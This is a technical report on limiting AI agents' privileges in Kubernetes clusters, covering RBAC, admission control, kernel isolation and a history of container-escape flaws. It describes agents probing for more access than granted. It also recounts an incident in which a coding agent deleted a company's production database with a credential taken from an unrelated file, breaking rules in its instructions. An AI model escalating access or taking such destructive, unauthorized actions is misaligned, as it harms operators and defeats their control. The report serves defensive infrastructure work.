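# Enforcing least privilege on autonomous AI agents at the infrastructure layer

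## What least privilege means in a cluster that runs AI agents

Least privilege is the rule in computer security that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out through tools such as a command line, reads the result and picks the next action. Many agents write code and run it. Companies commonly put agents in containers, which are processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine, and manage those containers with Kubernetes. Kubernetes is an orchestration layer that places containers on the machines of a cluster and controls what they may do there.

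In March 2026 the Kubernetes project announced Agent Sandbox, an add-on for running AI agents. The announcement contrasted early model calls, which lasted perhaps 50 milliseconds, with agents that may stay in place for weeks, mostly idle, and that need somewhere to write and execute "(often untrusted) code". A developer can write limits into such an agent's instructions, and the model will often follow them. Limits at the infrastructure layer apply whether or not the model complies, because the server rejects the request or the operating system blocks the call.

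### The 1975 principle

The standard wording of the rule comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on time-shared computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do by accident. Having fewer privileged programs also means fewer unintended interactions between them, and fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

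Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the paper, and some of the others also apply directly to a cluster. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system denies all access except what it explicitly permits. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of prohibitions because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock somebody out, and that person complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let somebody in, which ordinary use may never reveal. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

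Saltzer and Schroeder were modest about what such principles achieve. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so designers could prove success only by showing that they had anticipated every threat. Protecting any general-purpose shared machine is further complicated, they noted, because the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system".

### An agent begins where an intruder has to arrive

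An ordinary web service runs code that its developers wrote. An attacker on the internet has to find a flaw in that code before they can run their own commands inside the container. The container's isolation and the cluster's permissions are a second line of defence that matters only after the attacker has done this.

A coding agent's job is to run commands, so it can list files, install packages, open network connections and read any credential in its container without having to break in. If it starts to look for more access than it has, there is no earlier break-in to prevent or detect, so the usual first line of defence is absent.

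A probing agent is an AI agent that tries to get more access than it was granted. It may be trying to get past an error that blocks its task, following instructions that an outsider planted in a document it read, or pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. These differences matter to whoever trains the model, but the cluster's controls act on requests and system calls, and a request for a forbidden file looks the same in each case.

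Cluster operators have faced a similar problem before. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, the official guide to sharing a cluster, discusses content management systems whose customers may upload and run their own scripts. It reports a common recommendation to assume that untrusted code is malicious and to isolate it more strongly. Code that an agent writes is also untrusted, even if the operator trusts the model's developer, because in most deployments nobody reads the code before it runs. However, an agent inside a well-configured container starts with very little access and has to find a way to gain more.

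### The path of one request

Suppose an agent is writing software and needs a second pod to run its tests. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers. The agent sends its request to the API server, the central service that handles every change to the cluster. The request includes a service account token, the credential a pod uses to identify itself. Kubernetes puts such a token in every pod unless the operator turns this off.

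According to *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API*, part of the Kubernetes documentation, the API server authenticates a request once the connection is encrypted. It tries its configured authentication modules one after another until one accepts the credential, and it rejects the request if none does. If authentication succeeds, the server attaches a username to the request. This establishes only that the sender holds the token. The API server cannot distinguish an agent doing its assigned work from the same agent doing something else, or from another program that has copied the token.

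Authorization comes next, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists permitted actions on kinds of objects, and a binding attaches the role to an identity. RBAC rules can only grant permissions, so an identity with no binding can do almost nothing. This follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob may read pods in one project. The API server refuses his requests to create a pod there or to read pods in another project.

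Permission to change permissions needs special care. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether someone named O'Hara could read a particular file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can alter the list of people who have access, and whether he can alter the rule about who may alter that list. The same chain of checks applies in a cluster. The Kubernetes guide warns that if workloads can modify each other's objects, they can change or disable every other policy. It therefore ranks authorization as the most important kind of isolation in the control plane, the part of the cluster that runs Kubernetes itself.

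RBAC checks who is making a request, what action they want to take, and on what kind of object, but it does not examine the object's contents. Permission to create pods therefore covers both a harmless test pod and one that requests access to the host machine's files. Admission controllers examine the contents after authorization and can alter or reject the request before it takes effect. A rejection from any one of them blocks the request. Because they can stop requests this way, they are also a target for attackers.

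Admission controllers act on requests that create, modify, delete or connect to an object, but not on requests that only read. So when an agent asks to read a Secret, the type of object in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, RBAC is the last check. If an operator grants read access too broadly, admission rules cannot block the extra reads.

If the test pod passes, the API server validates the object and writes it to the cluster's store, but nothing is running yet. A scheduler assigns the pod to a node, one of the machines that run pods. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each node that starts and supervises its pods, picks up the assignment and calls the container runtime, a program such as runc that sets up and starts the container. The kubelet has its own credential for the API server, and an admission controller called NodeRestriction limits what that credential can change.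 The runtime runs with high privileges on the node. The controls at this stage are the security settings in the pod's specification. The runtime turns them into restrictions that the Linux kernel, the core of the node's operating system, enforces from then on.

The kernel is the last authority on the path and handles by far the most requests. Each time the agent's code opens a file or starts a program, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. These calls don't pass through the API server, so RBAC and admission control don't apply to them. The API server controls what the agent asks of the cluster, while the kernel controls what the agent does on its node. An agent probing for weaknesses can try either one, and strict settings on one do little to make up for a flaw in the other.

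### Two meanings of "namespace"

Both guards use something called a namespace, and the shared word causes real confusion about what separates one workload from another.

A Linux namespace is a kernel feature that wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own instance of it, as the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* describes. There are eight types. The mount namespace covers the file systems a process can reach, and the PID namespace covers the list of running processes. Network namespaces cover network devices and ports. User namespaces cover user and group identities, so a process can run as root, the all-powerful user, inside the container and as an ordinary user outside it. The remaining four cover hostnames, clocks, channels for messages between processes, and the root of the hierarchy the kernel uses to limit memory and processor time. Namespaces restrict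 a process's view of the machine but don't give it a separate kernel, so the same kernel code executes the system calls of every process on the machine.

A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of a cluster's objects. Kubernetes' *Namespaces* reference page describes it as a way to keep names separate and divide resources among teams by quota. Operators can also attach RBAC roles to a namespace so that an agent's token works only there, which helps enforce least privilege. The multi-tenancy guide reports that many operators give every workload its own namespace. But the division exists in the API server's records and does not cover cluster-wide objects, such as nodes and persistent volumes (the cluster's units of lasting storage).

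It also does not separate network traffic. By default, every pod in a cluster can communicate with every other pod, in any Kubernetes namespace and without encryption, and the cluster's name service resolves service names across all namespaces. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Operators can restrict traffic between pods with network policies, but if the cluster's network plugin does not support them, Kubernetes accepts the policies without enforcing them.

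Kubernetes namespaces and Linux namespaces set different boundaries. Two agents in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel. Containers in the same pod share a Linux network namespace and can reach each other as if they were on one machine.

### A container is a restricted process

To start an agent's container, the runtime starts a Linux process, places it in a set of Linux namespaces, gives it its own file system and caps its use of memory and processor time. The process shares a kernel with the kubelet and every other container on the node. According to the Kubernetes guide, containers are therefore a weaker boundary than virtual machines, because each virtual machine has its own kernel. Gaining access to the host machine from inside a container is called a container escape.

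Two further kernel features narrow what the process can do.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's powers into units called capabilities, which an operator can grant or withhold individually (*capabilities(7)*, Linux manual pages). A process can therefore run as root inside its container without being able to, for example, load new code into the kernel.

Seccomp (secure computing mode) restricts which system calls a process may make, and Kubernetes can apply a seccomp profile to a pod or a single container. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to reduce the part of the kernel that a program can reach.

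Both features follow least privilege closely, but the calls they permit still run in shared code. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" advises designers to minimize the mechanisms that all users share and depend on. On a Kubernetes node, the largest such mechanism is the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that errors in protection code escape notice because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, but a probing agent does make such attempts.

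How much this matters depends partly on who shares the kernel. Teams within one company trust each other to some degree, so a shared kernel is a common and defensible choice for them. Microsoft states in its guidance on securing container access that Kubernetes environments "aren't safe for hostile multitenant usage", where tenants may attack each other. Operators who want a stronger boundary can run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

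### PocketOS: a failure with no broken boundary

An agent can also do serious harm while its isolation holds. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a token from an unrelated file that Crane had created to manage web domains. In nine seconds, a single request removed the live data and made the backups on the same volume unavailable. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails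 fix that*, agreed that the request carried a valid credential and that the API honoured it as it would have for any script. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours and reported that Crane had confirmed the recovery of the data on the following Monday. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours.

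Crane's post quotes the agent's reply when it was asked afterwards for its reasons, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the action, but it does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Saltzer and Schroeder had made the same distinction about many systems of their day, which had features that prevented mistakes but did not stop a determined user. They held that it would be wrong to claim any security for such systems.

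Kubernetes would not have helped much. RBAC governs requests to the cluster's own API server, and this request went to Railway, an outside company. A container around the agent would have helped only if it had kept the token out of the agent's reach or blocked the connection to Railway. The same failure can happen inside a cluster. If an operator gives an agent's pod the token of a cluster-admin, an identity with every permission in the cluster, the API server will authenticate and authorize a destructive request as it would any other, and the audit log will attribute the request to a valid user.

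### What a CVE and a CVSS score record

No public register counts failures like the one at PocketOS, where a customer's token allowed more than its task needed. Known software vulnerabilities do have a public register, and each entry in it is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A CVE has an identifier made of a year and a number, names the affected product, and briefly describes the flaw. The software's maintainers usually publish an advisory alongside it that lists the affected and fixed versions.

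Counts of CVEs are evidence about boundaries, but they need interpretation. A CVE entry records that somebody found and reported a flaw, but not how many clusters ran the affected version, and often not whether anyone used the flaw in an attack. A component may have many entries because it is badly written or because many people have read its code carefully.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 counted as high and from 9.0 as critical. The base score reflects how far an attacker could read data, alter it or stop the system from working, and how difficult the attack is. Difficulty depends on whether the attacker can strike over a network or needs a foothold on the machine, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, how complex the attack is, and whether a user has to be tricked into helping. The base score does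 not estimate how likely an attack is.

CVSS gives a flaw a lower severity score when it is harder to exploit, which can understate the risk on nodes that host agents. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives complete control of the affected component, with a simple attack and no help from a user, scores 9.8 if anyone on the network can exploit it without an account. It scores 7.8 if the attacker first needs ordinary privileges on the machine. The score is lower because the attacker has to get onto the machine first, but an agent that runs code is already there. An operator who patches critical flaws at once and leaves high ones for later may therefore have the order wrong for these nodes. The lower score is sometimes justified, since a container with few capabilities and a tight seccomp profile gives an attacker less to work with than an ordinary user account, and some kernel flaws can't be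 exploited from inside it.

### When a boundary counts as reliable

For agents, a boundary is reliable if it holds against repeated attempts to cross it in a cluster patched at an ordinary pace. Requiring perfection would rule out every boundary in a cluster, since each has failed somewhere or will, and so would not help anyone choose between them.

Repetition belongs in the definition because an agent can try again with little effort. Its attempts are not independent, since a flaw that the operator has fixed stays fixed however often the agent tries it, and an unfixed one may work every time. If they were independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt would give about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Persistence mostly helps an agent by letting it look for more kinds of mistakes in more places. Saltzer and Schroeder found it hard to measure a computer's protection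 by the effort needed to defeat it, as one does with a safe, because the attacker's real route is to search for an error in the implementation, and nobody can estimate well how long that search will take.

Operators ordinarily install fixes within days or weeks of their release. Few do so within the hour, because a new kernel usually requires moving the pods off a node and restarting it. An agent that stays in place for weeks may well be there after a flaw becomes public and before the fix arrives, and flaws that nobody has reported remain open the whole time.

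Much of the available evidence is weaker than it looks by this standard. One failed escape attempt shows little about the boundary. An escape from a cluster that nobody has updated for years also shows little, beyond the operator's failure to update it. And even with a perfectly reliable boundary, an operator can have the problem PocketOS had, which was an agent with far too many permissions.

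## Container runtimes: runc, the NVIDIA toolkit and volume mounts

On most Kubernetes nodes, runc creates each container. The kubelet invokes runc through a higher-level runtime such as containerd, and runc normally runs as root on the host.

runc also has to work with material that it cannot trust. It takes its instructions from the container's configuration, which comes largely from the pod's specification, and it builds the container from an image, a packaged file system. Whoever made the image decided what each file in it is. Where runc expects a directory, the image may contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to some other path. If runc follows that link with root's powers, it can end up changing a file on the host. A container that is already running can also alter files that runc is about to use.

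Two other programs on a node are in the same position: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs), and the kubelet, which attaches storage to pods. How useful a flaw in any of them is to a probing agent depends on whether the agent controls the image, the pod's configuration, or only the inside of a container that somebody else set up.

### runc from 2019 to 2026

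In February 2019, runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai announced that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as root on the host (Sarai, 2019, *CVE-2019-5736*). This was possible because runc exposed its own program file to the container. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, gives a score of 8.6 and lists runc through 1.0-rc6 and Docker before 18.09.2 as affected.

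An attacker could exploit it when somebody started a container from the attacker's image or opened a session in an existing container to which the attacker already had write access. An agent with a shell has that write access from the start, and operators do open sessions in running containers, for example to debug them.

The next major flaw, CVE-2024-21626, was similar. runc left open a handle to a directory on the host, and a process starting in the container could obtain the handle. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, gave the flaw a severity score of 8.6 and announced the fix, version 1.1.12, released on 31 January 2024. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11.

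OSV's full advisory, *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024), divides the flaw into four variants. Two need a malicious image. The other two, which fit an agent's position, start inside a running container when an administrator runs a command there. The advisory calls this second pair "arguably more dangerous in practice", but each scores lower than its image-based counterpart because CVSS assumes that an attacker can trick a user into running a malicious image.

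*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three flaws that the runc maintainers disclosed on 5 November 2025, all of which could lead to a full container escape.

- CVE-2025-31133: runc hides sensitive kernel files by covering them with an empty device file taken from the container, and it did not make sure that the file really was that device.
- CVE-2025-52565: runc made much the same mistake with the device it uses as the container's console.
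- CVE-2025-52881: an attacker could redirect runc's own writes, including the ones that apply security labels, to a different kernel file from the one intended.

Each of the three flaws scored 7.3 under CVSS 4.0. The first and third affected every known version of runc, and the second affected every version since 1.0.0-rc3. The fixes are in 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2*, the 1.1 series got no fix because the maintainers no longer support it. A cluster that upgraded to 1.1.12 to fix the 2024 flaw and stayed there was open to all three.

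To exploit any of them, an attacker has to get a container started with custom mount settings, which specify which files to attach where. Sarai wrote that operators who do not run untrusted images from unknown sources are not exposed. However, a Dockerfile, the script for building an image, can also include such settings, and coding agents routinely write Dockerfiles. Whether this endangers a node depends on where the build runs. An operator who lets agents build images on shared nodes in effect lets them write part of runc's input.

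The 2026 entry is much milder. On 13 June, Sarai (2026) announced in *CVE-2026-41579* that runc would follow a symbolic link that an image had put in place of its device directory. An attacker could use this to delete host files with one specific name, or to create a fixed set of harmless-looking links on the host. It scored 3.3, and the maintainers released the fix (1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3) without the usual period of private notice to vendors. Docker users were safe because Docker covers the image with its own read-only layer, but containerd, which many Kubernetes clusters use, does not add one.

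### The toolkit that connects containers to GPUs

A container needs the host's driver files to use a GPU, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounts them as the container starts. In Kubernetes, the GPU Operator installs and manages the toolkit on each node. Clusters that run AI models on NVIDIA hardware commonly have both.

Wiz, a cloud security company, reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. The flaw was a check-then-use race, in which an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit acted on it. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), a crafted image could gain access to the host's file system if the toolkit was running with its default configuration. The flaw affected the toolkit through version 1.16.1 and the GPU Operator through 24.6.1, and NVIDIA fixed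 it in 1.16.2 and 24.6.2. OSV lists a severity score of 8.3, while *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an advisory from CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, lists 9.0.

The September update did not fully fix the problem. In February 2025 NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23359, which also scored 8.3. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) describes the same kind of race in the same default configuration, now affecting the toolkit through 1.17.3 and the GPU Operator through 24.9.1. The entry does not mention the earlier flaw, but *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, by the security company Trend Micro, calls the September update incomplete.

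The second fix changes a default so that the toolkit no longer automatically attaches certain compatibility libraries from the container. Because some applications depend on the old behaviour, NVIDIA provided a setting that restores it, with a warning that doing so removes the protection. A node with that setting enabled still has the flaw even if it runs the fixed version, so checking the version number is not enough to rule the flaw out.

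The last of the three, CVE-2025-23266, was a different kind of mistake, in how the toolkit starts helper programs on the host during a container's set-up. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), the toolkit did not restrict the environment variables (named settings a program inherits when it starts) passed to those helpers. NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0 and published it on 17 July 2025, six weeks after receiving the report. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) gives the fixed versions as 1.17.8 for the toolkit and 25.3.1 for the GPU Operator. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reported that Wiz's researchers had already won $30,000 for demonstrating the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest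 in Berlin.

The first two flaws did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of telling a runtime which devices a container should get. Switching to CDI was therefore good advice in 2024, and CDI is now the toolkit's default. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) notes that in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 the new flaw affected only CDI mode, so some operators who switched to avoid the earlier flaws became exposed to the new one.

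### Who counted the exposed clouds

The widely repeated figures for exposure come from Wiz. It estimated that CVE-2024-0132 affected over 35% of cloud environments, though Trend Micro reported the estimate as 33%. TechRepublic reported Wiz's estimate for CVE-2025-23266 as 37%.

Wiz, which sells cloud security, did not explain in its announcement of the 2024 flaw how it had counted environments or what it meant by an "environment". If an environment is a company's whole cloud account, a single GPU machine with an old toolkit would add that account to the total. The estimates are best read as a measure of how common the toolkit is.

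They give little indication of how many machines an attacker could have reached, since that depended on whose images the machines ran. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* rated that flaw important rather than critical because the attack needs a specially crafted image, none of Red Hat's signed images are crafted that way, and letting an attacker deploy an unsigned one "is not typical". Wiz agreed that urgency depends on how far an operator trusts its images, but pointed to companies that rent out shared GPU machines and let customers run any image they like. Red Hat's reasoning applies to an agent platform if the operator chooses the image, but a platform where agents can choose or build images looks much more like the rental companies.

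### Storage volumes and the kubelet

The kubelet's flaws involve subpath mounts, which attach one folder of a storage volume to a container instead of the whole volume. On 12 March 2018, Kubernetes (2018) disclosed CVE-2017-1002101, which let containers using subpath mounts reach files outside the volume, including any file on the host and the volumes of other containers. OSV's *CVE-2017-1002101* (2018) scores it 9.6 and lists versions 1.3 to 1.6 as affected, along with later ones before 1.7.14, 1.8.9 and 1.9.4. Even unprivileged pods could exploit it, subject to file permissions.

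The warning had been public for months. *How symlinks pwned Kubernetes (and how we fixed it)*, by Red Hat and Google engineers Šafránek and Au, dates the start of the process to November 2017, when a security practitioner posted on GitHub about how someone might misuse the feature.

In September 2021, three and a half years after the first disclosure, Cullen (2021), in *[kubernetes] CVE-2021-25741* announced another vulnerability in the same feature. A user who could create a container with subpath mounts might reach files outside the volume, including on the host, by exchanging a symbolic link. Kubernetes rated the severity high, and the published ratings work out to a score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-25741 kubernetes* (2021) lists the fixed versions as 1.22.2, 1.21.5, 1.20.11 and 1.19.15.

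In both cases the attacker needed a particular pod configuration but not a malicious image. The runc flaws of November 2025 scored lower than these Kubernetes flaws, at 7.3, although their outcome was at least as bad. The difference comes partly from the different versions of CVSS and partly from how each scorer classified the attack. Kubernetes scored its flaws as network attacks, because a user sends the pod to the API server. Sarai scored runc's as local attacks, and warned that anyone judging them from the position of Docker or Kubernetes would probably arrive at "a much higher severity".

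### Does one kind of error keep coming back?

Engineers who work on runtimes often attribute security flaws to confusion over which file a path refers to. The kernel resolves a path again each time a program uses it. If an attacker can change a link in the path after the program checks a file, the program may then open a different file.

Six of the eleven flaws above clearly fit. Database entries classify three as link-following errors: CVE-2017-1002101 (OpenCVE, *CVE-2017-1002101*, 2018), CVE-2025-52881 (OSV, *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm*, 2025) and CVE-2026-41579 (OSV, *CVE-2026-41579*). The advisories for the other three, CVE-2021-25741, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, describe an attacker replacing a file with a link. The first two NVIDIA flaws probably belong with these six. Their records mention only a race that gives access to the host's files, but Zero Day Initiative (2025) traced the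 second to missing locks in the function that mounts files.

The remaining three don't fit well. In 2019 and 2024, runc let a container reach something on the host that runc should have closed off, though misleading paths played a part in some variants of the 2024 flaw. The environment-variable flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit has an entirely different cause. More broadly, in all eleven, a program with root's powers acted on something that a less trusted party could influence.

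Eight out of eleven is a strong pattern, but these are well-known escapes, not a random sample. Some of the repetition also reflects where people were looking, because researchers look where others have already found something. Li Fubang, for instance, is credited on the 2024 runc flaw and all three from 2025, and Sarai credits his own research from several years earlier into the same class of problem.

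Better evidence comes from other teams that made the same mistake in separate code. crun, an alternative to runc, had its own version of the 2026 flaw. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* shows that NVIDIA fixed a link-following error, CVE-2025-23267, alongside CVE-2025-23266. In Kubernetes's official CVE list, the titles link five identifiers from 2018 and 2019 to one command for copying files in and out of containers, and one of those entries is titled "Incomplete fixes". Two entries from 2026 concern network storage drivers that could delete the wrong directories on a file server. Path confusion is typical of programs that handle files for containers, but not of Kubernetes flaws in general, since most of the list covers other problems, such as injected web-server settings and leaked tokens.

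### Why the first fix often falls short

The reliable fix is to open a file once, confirm what it is, and then do everything through that open handle without looking up the path again. Applying this to a large existing program takes a lot of work. The November 2025 release of runc contained more than 20 patches and needed substantial work on a separate library for handling paths safely.

The new code also caused failures. The kernel can refuse a safe lookup if another process is moving files at the same moment, and runc gave up after 32 tries. Sarai measured a worst-case failure rate of about 3% on a laptop under deliberately extreme load, and some vendors saw failures in their own tests. A later patch added more tries, and some vendors then reported a failure rate of effectively zero. The new code also rejected images with certain broken links until a further patch allowed them again. Maintainers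 whose code has to start millions of containers reliably have good reason to prefer a narrow fix.

However, a narrow fix can leave most of the problem in place. CVE-2025-52881 is a more sophisticated version of a flaw from 2019. (OSV lists the older flaw as CVE-2019-19921, while Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) names CVE-2019-16884 and calls its fix incomplete.) The earlier fix made runc check that it was writing security labels to a file of the right type, but not that it was the right file. The maintainers had discussed this gap at conferences as "future work" and were building a fuller solution when others reported the flaw.

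NVIDIA released the first fix for its toolkit on 26 September 2024, and the record of the second flaw appeared on 12 February 2025. Faster patching would not have made this boundary reliable during the four and a half months between those dates, because an operator who installed every update on the day of its release and ran the toolkit in its default configuration could still be exposed to a crafted image.

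Persistence can also help an agent exploit a race condition, because each attempt depends on timing and repeated tries against an unfixed flaw raise the chance that one succeeds. CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if exploiting it requires winning a race, which makes more sense for an attacker who gets one chance than for an agent that can start containers all day.

### What the maintainers recommend

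In announcing these flaws, the runc maintainers listed settings that would have blocked or limited most of them. They most strongly recommend user namespaces, under which root inside the container is an ordinary user on the host. The security policy of LXC, another container system, treats containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure, so its developers don't count escapes from them as security flaws.

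The table also covers AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that restrict which files a program may access. In a rootless container, runc itself runs as an ordinary user.

| Flaw | What the attacker had to control | What blocks or limits it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | The image, or a container that someone then enters | User namespaces block it | Default AppArmor profile; SELinux in one Fedora package |
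| CVE-2024-21626 | The image, or a container in which someone runs a command | User namespaces and SELinux reduce the damage; trusted images stop two of four variants | No general workaround |
| CVE-2025-31133 | Mount settings, or an untrusted image or Dockerfile | User namespaces; a non-root user in the container; default AppArmor profile | SELinux |
| CVE-2025-52565 | As above | User namespaces; a non-root user in the container; default SELinux policy | Default AppArmor profile |
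| CVE-2025-52881 | As above | Rootless containers | AppArmor and SELinux, against the full attack |
| CVE-2026-41579 | The image | Docker's read-only layer blocks it; user namespaces limit it | AppArmor and SELinux are of doubtful help |
| CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 | The image | CDI mode | Default configuration |
| CVE-2025-23266 | The image | Turning off one helper program | CDI mode, in older versions |
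| CVE-2017-1002101 and CVE-2021-25741 | The pod's volume settings | File permissions limit the first | Running without special privileges, for the first |

User namespaces protect well against these flaws, but not completely, even for runc. They only reduce the damage from the 2024 flaw, and for CVE-2025-52881 the maintainers suggest rootless containers instead. AppArmor and SELinux are less effective. Each stops only one of the first two flaws of November 2025, and CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker bypass both. They were not an independent second layer, because runc applies their labels and the flaw was in how it did so.

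Running the agent as a non-root user is the easiest setting in the table to adopt. It would have blocked two of the three flaws of November 2025 in containers that also forbid programs from gaining extra privileges when they start. But some coding agents expect to install system packages, which normally requires root.

Wiz draws the harsher conclusion from its two NVIDIA discoveries that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and that operators of shared systems should add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. The record supports Wiz where strangers choose the images, but the maintainers' position is more persuasive for a cluster where the operator controls the images and has turned on the recommended settings.

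The table implies one more control, which is to deny the agent permission to create pods and to build or choose images. Nearly every flaw in the table required influence over an image, a Dockerfile or a pod's configuration, and an agent without those permissions could not supply most of this input. Strict permissions at the API server usually do little about a flaw lower down, but here they would have kept the agent away from most of the flawed code. They would not have helped with the 2019 flaw or two variants of the 2024 one, which an agent inside its own container could exploit when an administrator ran a command in that container.

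## The shared Linux kernel

An agent without permission to create pods or choose images can still reach the kernel, which every program in a container calls constantly.

The kernel also stores the records that define a container, which are each process's user identity, capabilities, Linux namespaces and any seccomp filter. A flaw that lets a process alter kernel memory can therefore let it rewrite its own restrictions. Red Hat points out that when an agent sandbox combines seccomp, file-access rules and a network proxy on the node, all three depend on a sound kernel, and an attacker who corrupts the kernel may be able to corrupt the proxy too.

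A process with root on the node can read the files of every pod there, including service account tokens, and the kubelet's own credential. The API server still applies RBAC and admission rules, but to requests that carry other workloads' valid credentials. Pods on other nodes have their own kernels, so the flaw does not directly expose them.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined five products for running agents' code. One of them, Daytona, uses runc, and its sandbox shared the host's kernel. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies inside the sandbox until the operator patches the host. Docker's default seccomp profile narrows the exposure, but it still allows 361 system calls unconditionally. Daytona, however, started its containers in privileged mode, which turns the profile off.

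### Three flaws in early 2022

In January 2022 researchers disclosed CVE-2022-0185, a miscalculated length in the code that handles file system settings, which let a process write beyond its allocated memory. Huawei Cloud rates it important and lists kernels from 5.1-rc1 to before 5.16.2 as affected, with fixes in 5.4.174, 5.10.94, 5.15.17 and 5.16.2. An attacker needed a capability that containers normally lack, but could get it inside a new user namespace. Docker's default seccomp profile prevents a container from creating one, but Aqua Security pointed out that Kubernetes ran the same containers with that profile off. JFrog's *The Impact of CVE-2022-0185 Linux Kernel Vulnerability on Popular Kubernetes Engines* reported that two working exploits were already public.

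CVE-2022-0492, which followed on 4 February, was a missing privilege check in control groups, the kernel feature that limits a container's memory and processor time. Alibaba Cloud gives it a CVSS score of 7.0 and lists kernel versions from 2.6.24-rc1 as affected, with the fix in 5.17-rc3. According to Unit 42's *New Linux Vulnerability CVE-2022-0492 Affecting Cgroups*, any one of AppArmor, SELinux or seccomp would protect a container. Kubernetes did not apply seccomp by default, so on a default node protection depended on AppArmor or SELinux, and therefore on which Linux distribution the operator had installed and how.

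The third flaw, CVE-2022-0847 or "Dirty Pipe", scored 7.8. The kernel failed to clear a marker on a memory buffer, which let a process change the in-memory copy of a file it had permission only to read. The flaw affected kernels from 5.8 onwards. The fixed versions, 5.16.11, 5.15.25 and 5.10.102, came out on 23 February 2022, twelve days before Max Kellermann, who discovered the flaw, published the details. The default seccomp profile would not have blocked an attack, because exploiting the flaw takes only system calls that ordinary programs need.

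In June, Google Cloud's *Kubernetes Engine* (2022) release notes announced three more flaws, all memory-corruption bugs, that allowed "a full container breakout to root on the node". They affected every Linux cluster on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the company's managed Kubernetes service.

### Copy Fail

CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, has much the same effect as Dirty Pipe. A logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code lets an unprivileged process alter the in-memory copy of any file it can read, and all containers on a host share that copy. Ubuntu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.8 and lists every Ubuntu release before 26.04 as affected. The kernel developers fixed it in Linux 7.0, 6.19.12 and 6.18.22, and in later updates to older series, such as 6.12.85 and 6.6.137.

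The security company Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026. According to the timeline in InfoQ (2026), the fix entered the main kernel source on 1 April, and public disclosure followed on 29 April. Anyone reading the kernel source could therefore see the fix four weeks before most operators heard of the problem.

Vendors responded quickly after disclosure, though not all of them with a new kernel. Ubuntu first shipped an update that stopped the affected module from loading. According to LWN, this update required a reboot. Ubuntu then started its next round of kernel releases early, on 3 May (Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026)). Google issued a bulletin on 30 April and listed fixed versions of its node operating system, Container-Optimized OS, on 4 May.

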